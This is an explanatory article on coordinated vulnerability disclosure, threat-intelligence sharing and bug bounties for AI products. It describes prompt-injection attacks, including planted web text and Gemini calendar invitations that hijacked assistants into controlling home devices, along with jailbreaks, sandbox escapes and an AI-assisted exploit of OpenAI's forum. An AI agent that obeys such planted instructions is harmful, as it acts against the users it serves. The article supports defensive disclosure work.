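# Threat-intelligence sharing between AI developers and security firms, and bug bounties for AI vulnerabilities

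## Background: how software flaws are reported and attackers tracked

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn partly from outsiders about weaknesses in their systems and the people who misuse them. Some are independent researchers responding to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw under published rules. Others are security companies, emergency response teams and rival developers, which share threat intelligence, meaning evidence about who attackers are, what they want, and which tools and methods they use.

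Threat-intelligence sharing and bug bounties are both older than the AI industry, and most of their vocabulary comes from ordinary software. The central term is vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, for instance by reading private files, altering records or knocking a service offline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) coordinates reports between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies that must fix them. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD is short for coordinated vulnerability disclosure), defines a vulnerability slightly differently, as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, people can disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, and they often do when the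 system is an AI.

### One vulnerability from report to payment

curl is a free program, and a library inside many other programs, that moves data over networks. In February 2020 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, rewrote the part that connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, a kind of relay server. Such a relay accepts host names of up to 255 bytes. On meeting a longer name, curl should have looked up the address itself and passed on only the result. If the relay answered slowly, however, the new code lost track of that decision and copied the whole name into a block of memory that could be too small to hold it. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory, a kind of error that attackers can sometimes use to crash a program or take it over. The mistake sat there for 1,315 days, in code with more than twenty billion installations, as Stenberg (2023), in *How I made a heap overflow in curl*, recounts. The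 project had repeatedly run automated analysers over its code, and none of them flagged the function.

Jay Satiro, a long-standing contributor, found the flaw and reported it privately on Saturday 30 September 2023 through HackerOne, a company that runs a reporting platform for software makers. The next step was triage, which means checking an incoming report, judging its severity and sending it to the people who can fix it. The team confirmed the flaw quickly but took longer to agree on how severe it was. They first discussed the top rating, "critical", then settled on "high", according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2023), a newsletter written while the details were still secret.

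Most reports are never confirmed as vulnerabilities, but someone still has to read them. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that by September 2025 the curl team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week and had accumulated almost 600 in a little over six years. The team quickly closed most of them because they described no security problem. Over roughly five years it had confirmed about eighty vulnerabilities, of which Stenberg counted two rated above "medium".

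Satiro also wrote the patch. Deciding whom to tell before the release was harder. curl's source code is public, so anyone who reads a change to it can work backwards to the weakness. For serious cases, the team therefore usually holds back the fix until about 48 hours before a release. The embargo is the period in which a reported vulnerability stays private so that someone can fix it. On Tuesday 3 October, during the embargo, Stenberg shared the details with a mailing list for the maintainers of Linux and similar operating systems, so that they could have corrected versions ready on release day. Large companies soon wrote asking for the details as well. Stenberg refused everyone except members of that list and holders of curl support contracts who had a good reason to know. Some details still leaked a few hours early, through a patch that the Linux company Red Hat had left publicly visible.

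On 11 October, eleven days after the report, the project released the corrected version with an advisory that listed the affected versions, offered workarounds for people who could not upgrade, and credited Satiro. The advisory's identifier, CVE-2023-38545, comes from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which gives each entry an identifier so that vendors, customers and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Makers of common software can become numbering authorities and assign identifiers for their own products, as curl has since done. After publication, another researcher, RyotaK, worked out a further way to abuse the bug, which the project added to curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). One practical argument for publishing details is that people outside the embargo may notice things the original group missed.

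The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, paid Satiro 4,660 dollars, the largest reward for a curl vulnerability up to then. Another 1,165 dollars went to the project. curl no longer offers rewards, and it asks reporters to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to its public issue tracker. Only high and critical ones still go through the private process.

### What each party wants

Satiro already knew the curl team, but most finders are strangers to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the product). They may want money, credit, a safer product or something to put on a CV. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* warns maintainers that finders also have incentives to stay quiet, "sometimes including cash". An unfixed vulnerability is valuable to attackers, and a finder who reports it gives up that value.

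Bounties are one answer to this. They began in 1983, when the start-up Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle, nicknamed the "bug", to anyone who found a bug in its operating system (*Bounties Mount for Bugs*, Communications of the ACM). Few companies copied the idea until 1995, when Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its web browser (*Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, Duo). The security firm iDefense followed in 2002 and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in 2004 (*The Bug Bounty Model*, Dark Reading).

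The vendor wants accurate reports, time to repair the product and no unexpected press coverage. A bounty brings in more reports, both good and bad, and the vendor's staff must spend time on the bad ones. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd receive and track reports for many vendors, and can take on some of the triage and payments. Vendors are their customers, but a platform that finders distrust has little to offer a vendor, so it has to keep both sides reasonably satisfied. A vendor can also use a platform only to receive reports privately, without paying finders, as curl now does.

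A response team such as CERT/CC has no product of its own to protect when a finder and a vendor disagree. A finder may turn to it when a vendor does not answer, or when one vulnerability affects products from many companies. It now handles cases involving AI systems too. If CERT/CC accepts a case, it tries to reach the vendor, helps test a patch where useful, and helps notify other companies that build on the same code.

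Users, who come last in the process, benefit from both secrecy and disclosure. They are safer if attackers do not hear of a vulnerability before a fix exists. Once there is a fix, somebody has to install it, and people are much less likely to install a fix that nobody has explained. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that if nobody deploys the fix, "the rest of the exercise is futile".

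### Between silence and immediate publication

The institutions that manage this conflict date back to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988. Within hours it reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers, by the estimate in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris Worm*. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Two scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended up leading the response, and on 14 November the first Computer Emergency Response Team was formed at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA (1988) announced the team publicly a month later and gave it two jobs that have stayed together since. It was to help during emergencies and serve as a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities.

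A finder with no such team to call could publish the flaw immediately, which warns users but also helps attackers exploit it before a fix exists. Telling nobody leaves users exposed to whoever finds the flaw next. If the finder tells only the vendor and promises to wait indefinitely, the vendor has little reason to hurry. Coordinated disclosure grew out of these problems as a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately first, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline.

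The deadline for publication was the contested part. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions possible. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period. Its guidance in *Disclosure Timing* supports publishing sooner if there is evidence that attackers are already using the vulnerability, or if the vendor fails to respond or denies the problem.

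The custom of giving vendors about 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published owes much to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software. Before the team set a 90-day limit, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025). In February 2015 Google extended the limit to the whole company, citing as precedents Yahoo's 90-day limit and the 120-day limit of ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerability reports (Google, 2015).

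By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Project Zero had reported under its deadline. The team also reported that one vendor had become 40 per cent faster over seven years. So vendors can evidently meet a limit of this length when Google enforces it. It is harder to tell how much of the speed was a net gain, because Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritised its reports over others that came without a deadline.

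Publishing an unfixed vulnerability also reveals it to criminals. Project Zero's answer to this objection was that its reports usually covered only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a vulnerability without help. That argument depends on attacks being hard to build, and AI has made them easier. Project Zero's limit is still 90 days in December 2026, but Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), written for the team, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) both set out shorter periods that begin in 2027.

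### Evidence about attackers

Even when a vulnerability is published together with a fix, users have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to Meta. The fix and the announcement came out together on 3 December, and working attack code was circulating publicly about 30 hours later, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025). On 5 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. The entry, as reproduced by the public vulnerability database GCVE, now also records use in ransomware attacks and includes an instruction to check exposed systems for signs of compromise after applying the fix.

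That instruction marks the point where vulnerability handling turns into threat intelligence. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. To find an intruder, a defender needs to know what traces to look for. The simplest are indicators, which are concrete traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents), that others can search for in their own records. Indicators are easy to share and to check by machine, but they quickly become outdated because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. Knowledge of an attacker's methods stays useful longer. If a group always begins by posing as a recruiter and then sends a fake skills test, a defender can watch for that pattern even when every name, address and file has changed.

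No single company sees the whole of such an operation. In the false recruiter example, the email provider sees the messages going out, the hosting company sees who rents the server behind the skills test, and the victim's employer sees a strange program start on a laptop. An AI developer might see one account asking for forty polite recruitment letters, which on its own looks like ordinary recruiting work. If one of these companies passes an address or account name to another, they can connect observations that seemed unremarkable separately and build a case.

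When the Morris worm spread, programmers at MIT, Utah and Berkeley all took it apart, and "fragments of understanding were emerging in different organizations", William Scherlis of DARPA later told Communications of the ACM. He and his DARPA colleague Squires helped to check the fragments and distribute the fixes. Scherlis recalled that the founders wanted a permanent venue because institutions needed somewhere to share information that they might not want to make public. They expected many response teams to follow, since in his view nobody would have trusted a single one enough. Trust is still the main obstacle, because an organisation that reports an attack may reveal its own weaknesses, its customers' data or how it monitors its users.

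### Terms that AI adds

Language models, which produce text in reply to a written prompt, have added their own terms. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives output its safeguards are meant to block. For example, the developer of a restaurant guide built on a language model might set it to keep the chefs' recipes secret. A diner who gets a sauce recipe out of the guide by wrapping the request in a story has jailbroken it. To prevent this, the developer might add a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. Here, the classifier would check each reply before the diner sees it and block any that contained a recipe.

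If the guide can also book tables and send emails, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions. Agents are vulnerable to third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it act against its user. For example, a restaurant owner could hide a line in a web page telling visiting agents to order the most expensive menu, and an agent that obeyed would spend the diner's money on it. This diner has done nothing wrong, unlike one who jailbreaks the guide to get around its safeguards.

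The second case resembles an ordinary vulnerability because an outsider has gained control of something that belongs to the user. The leaked recipe and a model that gives bad advice are harder to classify. The broader term "flaw" covers all of these. It means model behaviour outside the system's intended design and scope, whether or not it is a security weakness.

AI developers therefore receive two kinds of report from outside. The first, about flaws in the system, usually comes from a researcher who wants the flaw fixed and may want payment. It may eventually be published, as Satiro's was. The second is about people who misuse the system, for example to write fraudulent emails or malicious code. It tends to come from a security firm, a government agency or a competitor, and the developer may have good reason to keep it quiet, because attackers who learn which traces exposed them will stop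 leaving those traces.

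## Which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities and which are paid for

An outside researcher who makes a chatbot misbehave has to work out whether the developer will consider this a vulnerability, a lesser flaw or no flaw at all. That classification determines which team reads the report and whether the researcher is paid. The curl team had no such doubt about its overflow, because a program isn't supposed to write over its own memory this way. Language models are harder to judge because they can answer the same question differently on each attempt, developers expect some mistakes, and often no document sets out the right answer.

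### Two definitions and five cases

Under the CVE catalogue's definition, a vulnerability must be exploitable and must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, objected that many of the AI problems people complain about most, such as bias, do not meet this definition. They proposed the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope, where intent covers the model's stated purpose, intended users and expected performance, and scope covers the limits of proper use, including known weaknesses.

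Flaws are judged against the developer's own documentation, so a developer that promised very little would have few flaws. To address this, Cattell and colleagues proposed adding uses to the scope once they became common, even if the developer had not foreseen them, and having an independent panel settle disputes.

A single mistake does not usually count as a flaw. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, and a report of one missed message may only lead to a small addition to the training data. Even thousands of missed messages may not change much. A report that explains an easy, repeatable way past the filter is far more useful. Cattell and colleagues allow for errors so serious that one occurrence is enough, and they leave it to case-by-case judgement which errors qualify.

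A stolen account is the easiest case to classify. If a mistake in a chatbot's login page lets an attacker into someone's account to read private conversations, that mistake is a vulnerability by any definition. The definition of a flaw, read literally, excludes this case because the model itself has done nothing unexpected, but most people use "flaw" more loosely to include security weaknesses of every kind.

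An agent that follows instructions planted in a web page or an email has a vulnerability too, though in this case the weakness is in the model. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated such attacks on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. The attacker sent an email or calendar invitation containing instructions, which the assistant followed when the user later asked about emails or events. The attacker could then switch on appliances in the user's home or record the user over Zoom. Google deployed mitigations after the researchers reported the attacks.

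This kind of attack doesn't need a coding error like the one in curl, because the model only has to mistake something it reads for an instruction. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe the argument that it is still a vulnerability because the outcome matters more than the mechanism. On this view, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it goes through a badly built database form or a language model.

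At the other extreme, a rude answer is not a vulnerability, because nobody has lost data or control of anything. It might be a flaw if the developer had promised a polite assistant, but one rude reply could equally be an ordinary error that users expect. A user who worked hard to provoke the reply has little reason to complain.

It is less clear whether leaked reasoning counts as a vulnerability. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may hide some of that text, for example so that competitors cannot train on it. Extracting the hidden text harms no other user, but the developer loses confidential information. The leak fits the definition of a vulnerability if the system is meant to protect the developer's own secrets. OpenAI pays for reports of such leaks through a safety programme rather than its security one.

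The two definitions differ most over biased output. Cattell and colleagues imagine a developer that claims its model treats demographic groups equally, and an independent auditor that confirms the claim. Someone later finds bias against a group that the auditor never examined. This bias is a flaw because the developer had made equal treatment part of the model's intent, but it is not a vulnerability because there is no attacker and no stolen data. It is also hard to prove, since one unfair answer could be chance, and a long list of them can mislead if the person reporting them picked only the bad ones. The developer can also reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check.

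### What the programmes pay for

Bounty programmes avoid most of this argument by listing the outcomes they pay for. OpenAI runs two programmes on Bugcrowd. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities, and its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covers abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff can move reports between the two. Google has had a single programme for its AI products since October 2025. 0DIN, which belongs to the Firefox maker Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' models.

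| Programme and date of terms | Pays for | Does not pay for | Highest reward in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty, November 2026 | Security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and other products | Safety and abuse issues, which go to the Safety Bug Bounty | 100,000, or about 172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaked reasoning, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks, and other content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm | 7,500 |
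| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, model theft | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, and prompt injections with no qualifying effect | 20,000, or 30,000 with bonuses |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | Jailbreaks, escapes from a model's sandbox, manipulated content, extraction of model weights | Certain subjects for certain models, such as illicit drugs | 15,000 |

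OpenAI's security programme has by far the highest maximum reward. The maximum was 20,000 dollars until March 2025, when the company raised it to 100,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI kept that figure for exceptional findings, set a base limit of 30,000 dollars for other critical vulnerabilities in its core products, and introduced bonuses that multiply the base reward.

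Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* calculates the largest possible payout. OpenAI offers a base reward of up to 100,000 dollars for an exceptional vulnerability in ChatGPT, such as one that lets an attacker read other people's messages. A 1.30 multiplier for flaws in recently launched features raises this to 130,000 dollars, and a 1.15 multiplier for a high-quality report raises it to 149,500. A researcher in the top tier of the loyalty scheme receives 171,925 dollars, which implies another multiplier of 1.15. With the same three bonuses, an ordinary critical finding at the 30,000-dollar limit would earn about 51,600 dollars.

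Typical rewards are much smaller. In spring 2026 the security programme had rewarded 417 findings, and the average payout over the previous three months was 590.95 dollars, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The November change should raise that average because the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Four times the old average would still be less than 2,400 dollars. Punto Informatico observed that OpenAI had also been paying less than its competitors, and had given the firm Parameter Labs only 5,000 dollars for a vulnerability that exposed private chats. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days.

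The Safety Bug Bounty costs OpenAI less and has a wider scope. It covers agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and ways to evade suspensions or controls on automated use. For issues not on the list, OpenAI asks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report can earn the full 7,500 dollars only if it describes a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommends a way to reduce it, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The first two rewards averaged 500 dollars.

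This was still a real change from the terms OpenAI published on Bugcrowd in 2024, under which problems with the content of prompts and responses earned nothing unless they also had a security impact that staff could verify directly. Leaked reasoning and harmful actions by agents now have their own entries. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk.

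Google pays for the effect of an attack, not the technique. This explains why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections are out of scope, while heise's *Google* reported that some of them qualify. A prompt injection that makes Gemini give a silly answer earns nothing, but one that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account can earn the top reward. Google (2023) made the same distinction when it first accepted reports about generative AI. It excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session, and it paid for the extraction of a product's hidden instructions only if they contained sensitive information.

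The reward depends on the product as well as the harm. A flaw that lets an attacker alter a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in Google's flagship products, such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a second tier that includes its coding agent, Jules. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for good reports can raise the highest reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The programme covers only problems in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral, so it would not cover a stolen password for a Gemini account. The freeze that Google imposed in October 2026 after a flood of automated reports applied to its open-source programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

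Google pays up to 5,000 dollars for flaws that allow model theft, a quarter of its reward for those that allow an attacker to take over a user's data, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. By contrast, the highest price in 0DIN's *Program Scope* is 15,000 dollars, for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. 0DIN pays 2,500 dollars for using a model's ability to run code to escape its sandbox, the sealed area in which that code runs, and 500 to 1,000 dollars for an ordinary jailbreak. It also lists a price of 100 dollars for getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions, but marks that category as not applicable for every model on its list, so it seems to have stopped buying such reports.

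0DIN's list covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so a researcher can sell a jailbreak that the model's own developer would not pay for. 0DIN refuses jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok if they produce only information about illicit drugs.

Other large developers' rules differed as of August 2025, when Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies. Microsoft published a separate severity table for AI systems and revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in their sample. Meta listed reasons for reducing a payout, such as the flaw giving only limited internal access. Anthropic's policy invited reports about model safety as well as security.

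### Vulnerabilities without a CVE

The rules for paying for a flaw differ from the rules for recording it publicly. OpenAI (2025) assigns its own CVE identifiers, as curl does. Its assignment policy covers technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident but false answers) and ways around content policy. OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the policy, so even OpenAI does not use "vulnerability" only for security flaws.

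Many undisputed security vulnerabilities will not get an identifier either. OpenAI generally assigns one only for software that it distributes, not for problems on its own servers. The vulnerability must also be exploitable and important. Precautionary fixes and misconfigured systems do not qualify.

The distinction has a practical reason. When curl's maintainers fixed the overflow, every user had to install the new version, and the identifier helped them check whether they were affected. ChatGPT's users have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes a fault on its servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot see which version of an online model they are using and cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has corrected it.

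As a result, an AI company's CVE count is a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities it has had. A mistake that exposed every private conversation in ChatGPT could earn its finder $100,000 and never get a CVE entry. A smaller problem in a coding tool that people install on their own computers could get one, even if it begins with a prompt injection. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an advisory about a prompt injection that let an attacker run arbitrary code through its agent.

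OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, but other organizations can still treat them as vulnerabilities. CERT/CC has issued a vulnerability note about jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, and described them as "of low severity on their own".

### Proving that an attack works half the time

OpenAI's safety programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack succeeds at least 50 per cent of the time. Ordinary bounties seldom need such a rule, because the same input to the same program usually has the same effect. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that Google staff may be unable to reproduce an AI attack even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, and a problem can vanish and return as the developer adjusts the model. Sometimes the same input gives a different output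 even when nothing has changed. When an attack fails in Google's tests, the staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts.

Ruling out an attack that rarely works takes a lot of testing. An attack with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the true rate is 50 per cent, five attempts give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A high success-rate threshold therefore saves the triage team a lot of work.

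The finder has to do more, because a success or two does not establish a rate. Suppose that an attack hijacks the agent in 7 trials out of 10. The observed rate of 70 per cent is well above the threshold, but ten trials are very few. The uncertainty can be expressed as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For 7 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below half. An attack that worked exactly half the time would succeed in seven or more trials out of ten about 17 per cent of the time.

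With 70 successes in 100 trials, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent, which is entirely above the threshold. If a programme required the whole interval to be above the threshold, a finder would need 9 successes in 10 trials, 15 in 20, or 61 in 100. OpenAI's announcement specifies only the percentage, not the number of trials or level of confidence. Seven successes out of ten would satisfy the wording, but the triage team might get four out of ten with the same attack without either side having made a mistake.

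The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble a real victim's situation. A hundred attempts made in one afternoon, on one account with the same settings, show little about how well the attack would work on other users or after an update. A finder can make the evidence more useful by recording the model, settings and date, and counting failures as carefully as successes.

An attack can be dangerous even if its success rate falls below the 50 per cent rule's threshold. If 100,000 agents read a planted text and only one in a hundred obeys it, the attacker still controls a thousand agents. Planted text costs almost nothing to distribute, so a criminal can tolerate a failure rate that would make a report ineligible. The rule is a sensible way to ration staff time, but a developer that relied on it alone would miss some flaws worth fixing.

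### The case against paying for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can also fail the reproducibility test, but Google has broader reasons for not paying rewards for them. Google security engineer Brown and policy counsel Jaycox gave three in December 2024.

A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. A diner who talks a restaurant guide into revealing a recipe, for example, has not touched anyone else's account. But a jailbreak can also harm people who may never have used the product, such as the victims of a fraud that the model helped someone commit. Google's 2023 rules partly address this, since they also excluded harmful information that was already available online, where the model adds little. Some harmful answers do add more than that, and OpenAI's private campaigns on biological risk would make no sense otherwise. The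 difficulty of measuring impact is therefore a good reason to pay little for most jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to pay nothing for any of them.

Google also has trouble deciding whether two jailbreak reports are duplicates. Bounties normally reward the first person to report a bug, and in ordinary software, two reports usually describe the same bug if a single patch stops both attacks. But two jailbreaks can use the same idea in completely different words, and training the model to resist one may or may not stop the other. Brown and Jaycox could not find specific rules for duplicates that fit the practice of rewarding the first reporter.

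A buyer can avoid this problem by changing what it pays for. 0DIN has a price range for jailbreaks and refuses subjects it no longer wants for a given model. Other bounties pay only for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, so rewording a trick for one question earns nothing. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, which would pay them for the work rather than for being first. All of these methods leave something out. Grants, for example, don't reward someone outside the selected group who finds a serious jailbreak by accident.

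The most common argument is that the supply of such flaws may be endless. Brown and Jaycox wrote that any model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and that mitigating them all may be completely infeasible. OpenAI's 2024 terms similarly stated that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Companies pay for bugs in ordinary software, though nobody has shown that the supply of those is finite in any useful sense either. A jailbreak report can help even if other jailbreaks remain, for instance by giving the developer examples for training a classifier. OpenAI's own terms asked people to submit jailbreaks through an unpaid form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model, so the company evidently saw some value in the reports. An endless supply of jailbreaks would still create a cost problem, because at a fixed price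 for each one, a patient researcher could keep producing variations for as long as the developer kept paying. A developer can limit that expense with a budget, a closing date or a narrow target, but a general programme that is always open has none of these.

When Google opened its dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025, it said a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". *How we're securing the AI frontier* directs those concerns to the reporting tools inside each product. Google wants such reports to include the model, the context and other metadata so that its staff can reproduce the problem. But a researcher who has spent weeks on a jailbreak uses the same channel as a customer who disliked an answer. Google's programme offers no reward for the jailbreak, so a researcher who wants one has a reason to take it to 0DIN instead.

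These reasons justify leaving jailbreaks out of a general programme that pays the first person to report each bug, but they are not arguments against a separate programme with its own target and prices. Brown and Jaycox did not claim they were, and acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". They also reported steady demand from researchers for a wider scope and promised to keep reviewing the question. Google kept the exclusion when it rewrote its rules ten months later.

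### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao and colleagues wanted to know how common such exclusions were. They took lists of AI products from the market research company Gartner and merged the entries for each company, which left 264 vendors. They then searched bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the standard file where sites can publish a security contact, and found 168 policy documents. For the 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities, the researchers sorted 422 passages by theme and used archived versions to trace how the rules had changed. Two of them independently coded the same sample of 100 passages and largely agreed.

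Of the 264 vendors, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, and 16 per cent accepted reports under published rules but did not pay for them. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18 per cent of vendors mentioned AI issues, but the share was 48 per cent among companies that build their own models.

The researchers also counted how often the policies placed each type of AI problem in or out of scope.

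| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extraction of a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Most vendors named only a few types of flaw, so one or two policy changes would noticeably shift the proportions, but the pattern is clear enough. Vendors nearly always accept a problem when they describe it as a security breach, and they become less willing as the description moves towards the model's output. To explain exclusions, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected from a model, and five cited poor reproducibility. Only two said they could not patch the problem, although that argument is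 prominent at OpenAI and Google.

Of 33 vendor bounties that covered AI vulnerabilities and had public reward information, 20 used the same scale for AI and conventional findings. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the 33 set its highest AI reward above its highest conventional one.

Vendors prioritise different failures from those that reach the news. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database and found that 41 per cent involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about these. But the database relies heavily on press coverage, and newspapers are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that a company quietly fixed. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these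 problems, but do not argue that vendors should pay for reports of them. They note that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

The study's data end in August 2025, before Google opened its dedicated programme and OpenAI began to pay for safety issues. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among eight vendors that sent AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI now pays for reports of hijacked agents and leaked reasoning, but most jailbreaks still go to an unpaid channel.

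A written policy is also an imperfect guide to what a company will accept. The largest group in the study, 115 vendors, had reporting channels but had not updated their policies to cover AI. Cursor was in this group when it fixed the prompt injection in its agent.

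## What outside researchers have found in AI products

A company's bounty payments show which reports it has accepted more directly than its written policy does. Google announced in October 2025 that it had paid researchers more than $430,000 over the previous two years for reporting flaws in its AI products. In 2024, it paid nearly $12 million for flaws across all its products. OpenAI's security programme had rewarded 417 findings by spring 2026, but that figure is harder to interpret because many of the findings may have had nothing to do with a model.

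In its 2025 *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, HackerOne counted 210 per cent more valid reports about AI than a year earlier. The number of customer programmes that included AI grew faster, by 270 per cent to 1,121, so the average such programme received about 16 per cent fewer valid AI reports. The rise in reports therefore does not by itself show that AI products became less secure. Valid reports about prompt injection rose by 540 per cent, faster than the number of programmes, though some of that growth may mean only that more researchers had learned to look for the problem.

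Not every accepted report leads to a repair. In its review of 2024, Google said it had received more than 150 reports through its generative AI bounty and paid over $55,000, and one in six reports had led to key improvements.

Totals like these show that outsiders keep finding flaws that a company's own staff missed, but not how many flaws remain. A year with few reports might mean that the product is safer or just that researchers moved to better-paid work. The totals also count a trivial leak the same as a break-in.

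### From a help forum to OpenAI's source code

One of the most serious known findings at an AI company would add just one to such a count. In July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal source code through its public help forum. They describe the finding in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

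The forum runs on Discourse, a widely used program for online communities, and users can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers suspected that someone who controlled the forum could use that connection to get into other OpenAI services. On 23 July they began to examine how Discourse handled uploaded images. It relied on a free library called libheif for some image formats. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to check the installed copy for security problems, and the model found a memory overflow, the same general kind of mistake as the one in curl.

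Opus 4.8 could not turn the overflow into an attack that worked reliably against a standard Discourse installation. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight, Bradbury reported in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026).

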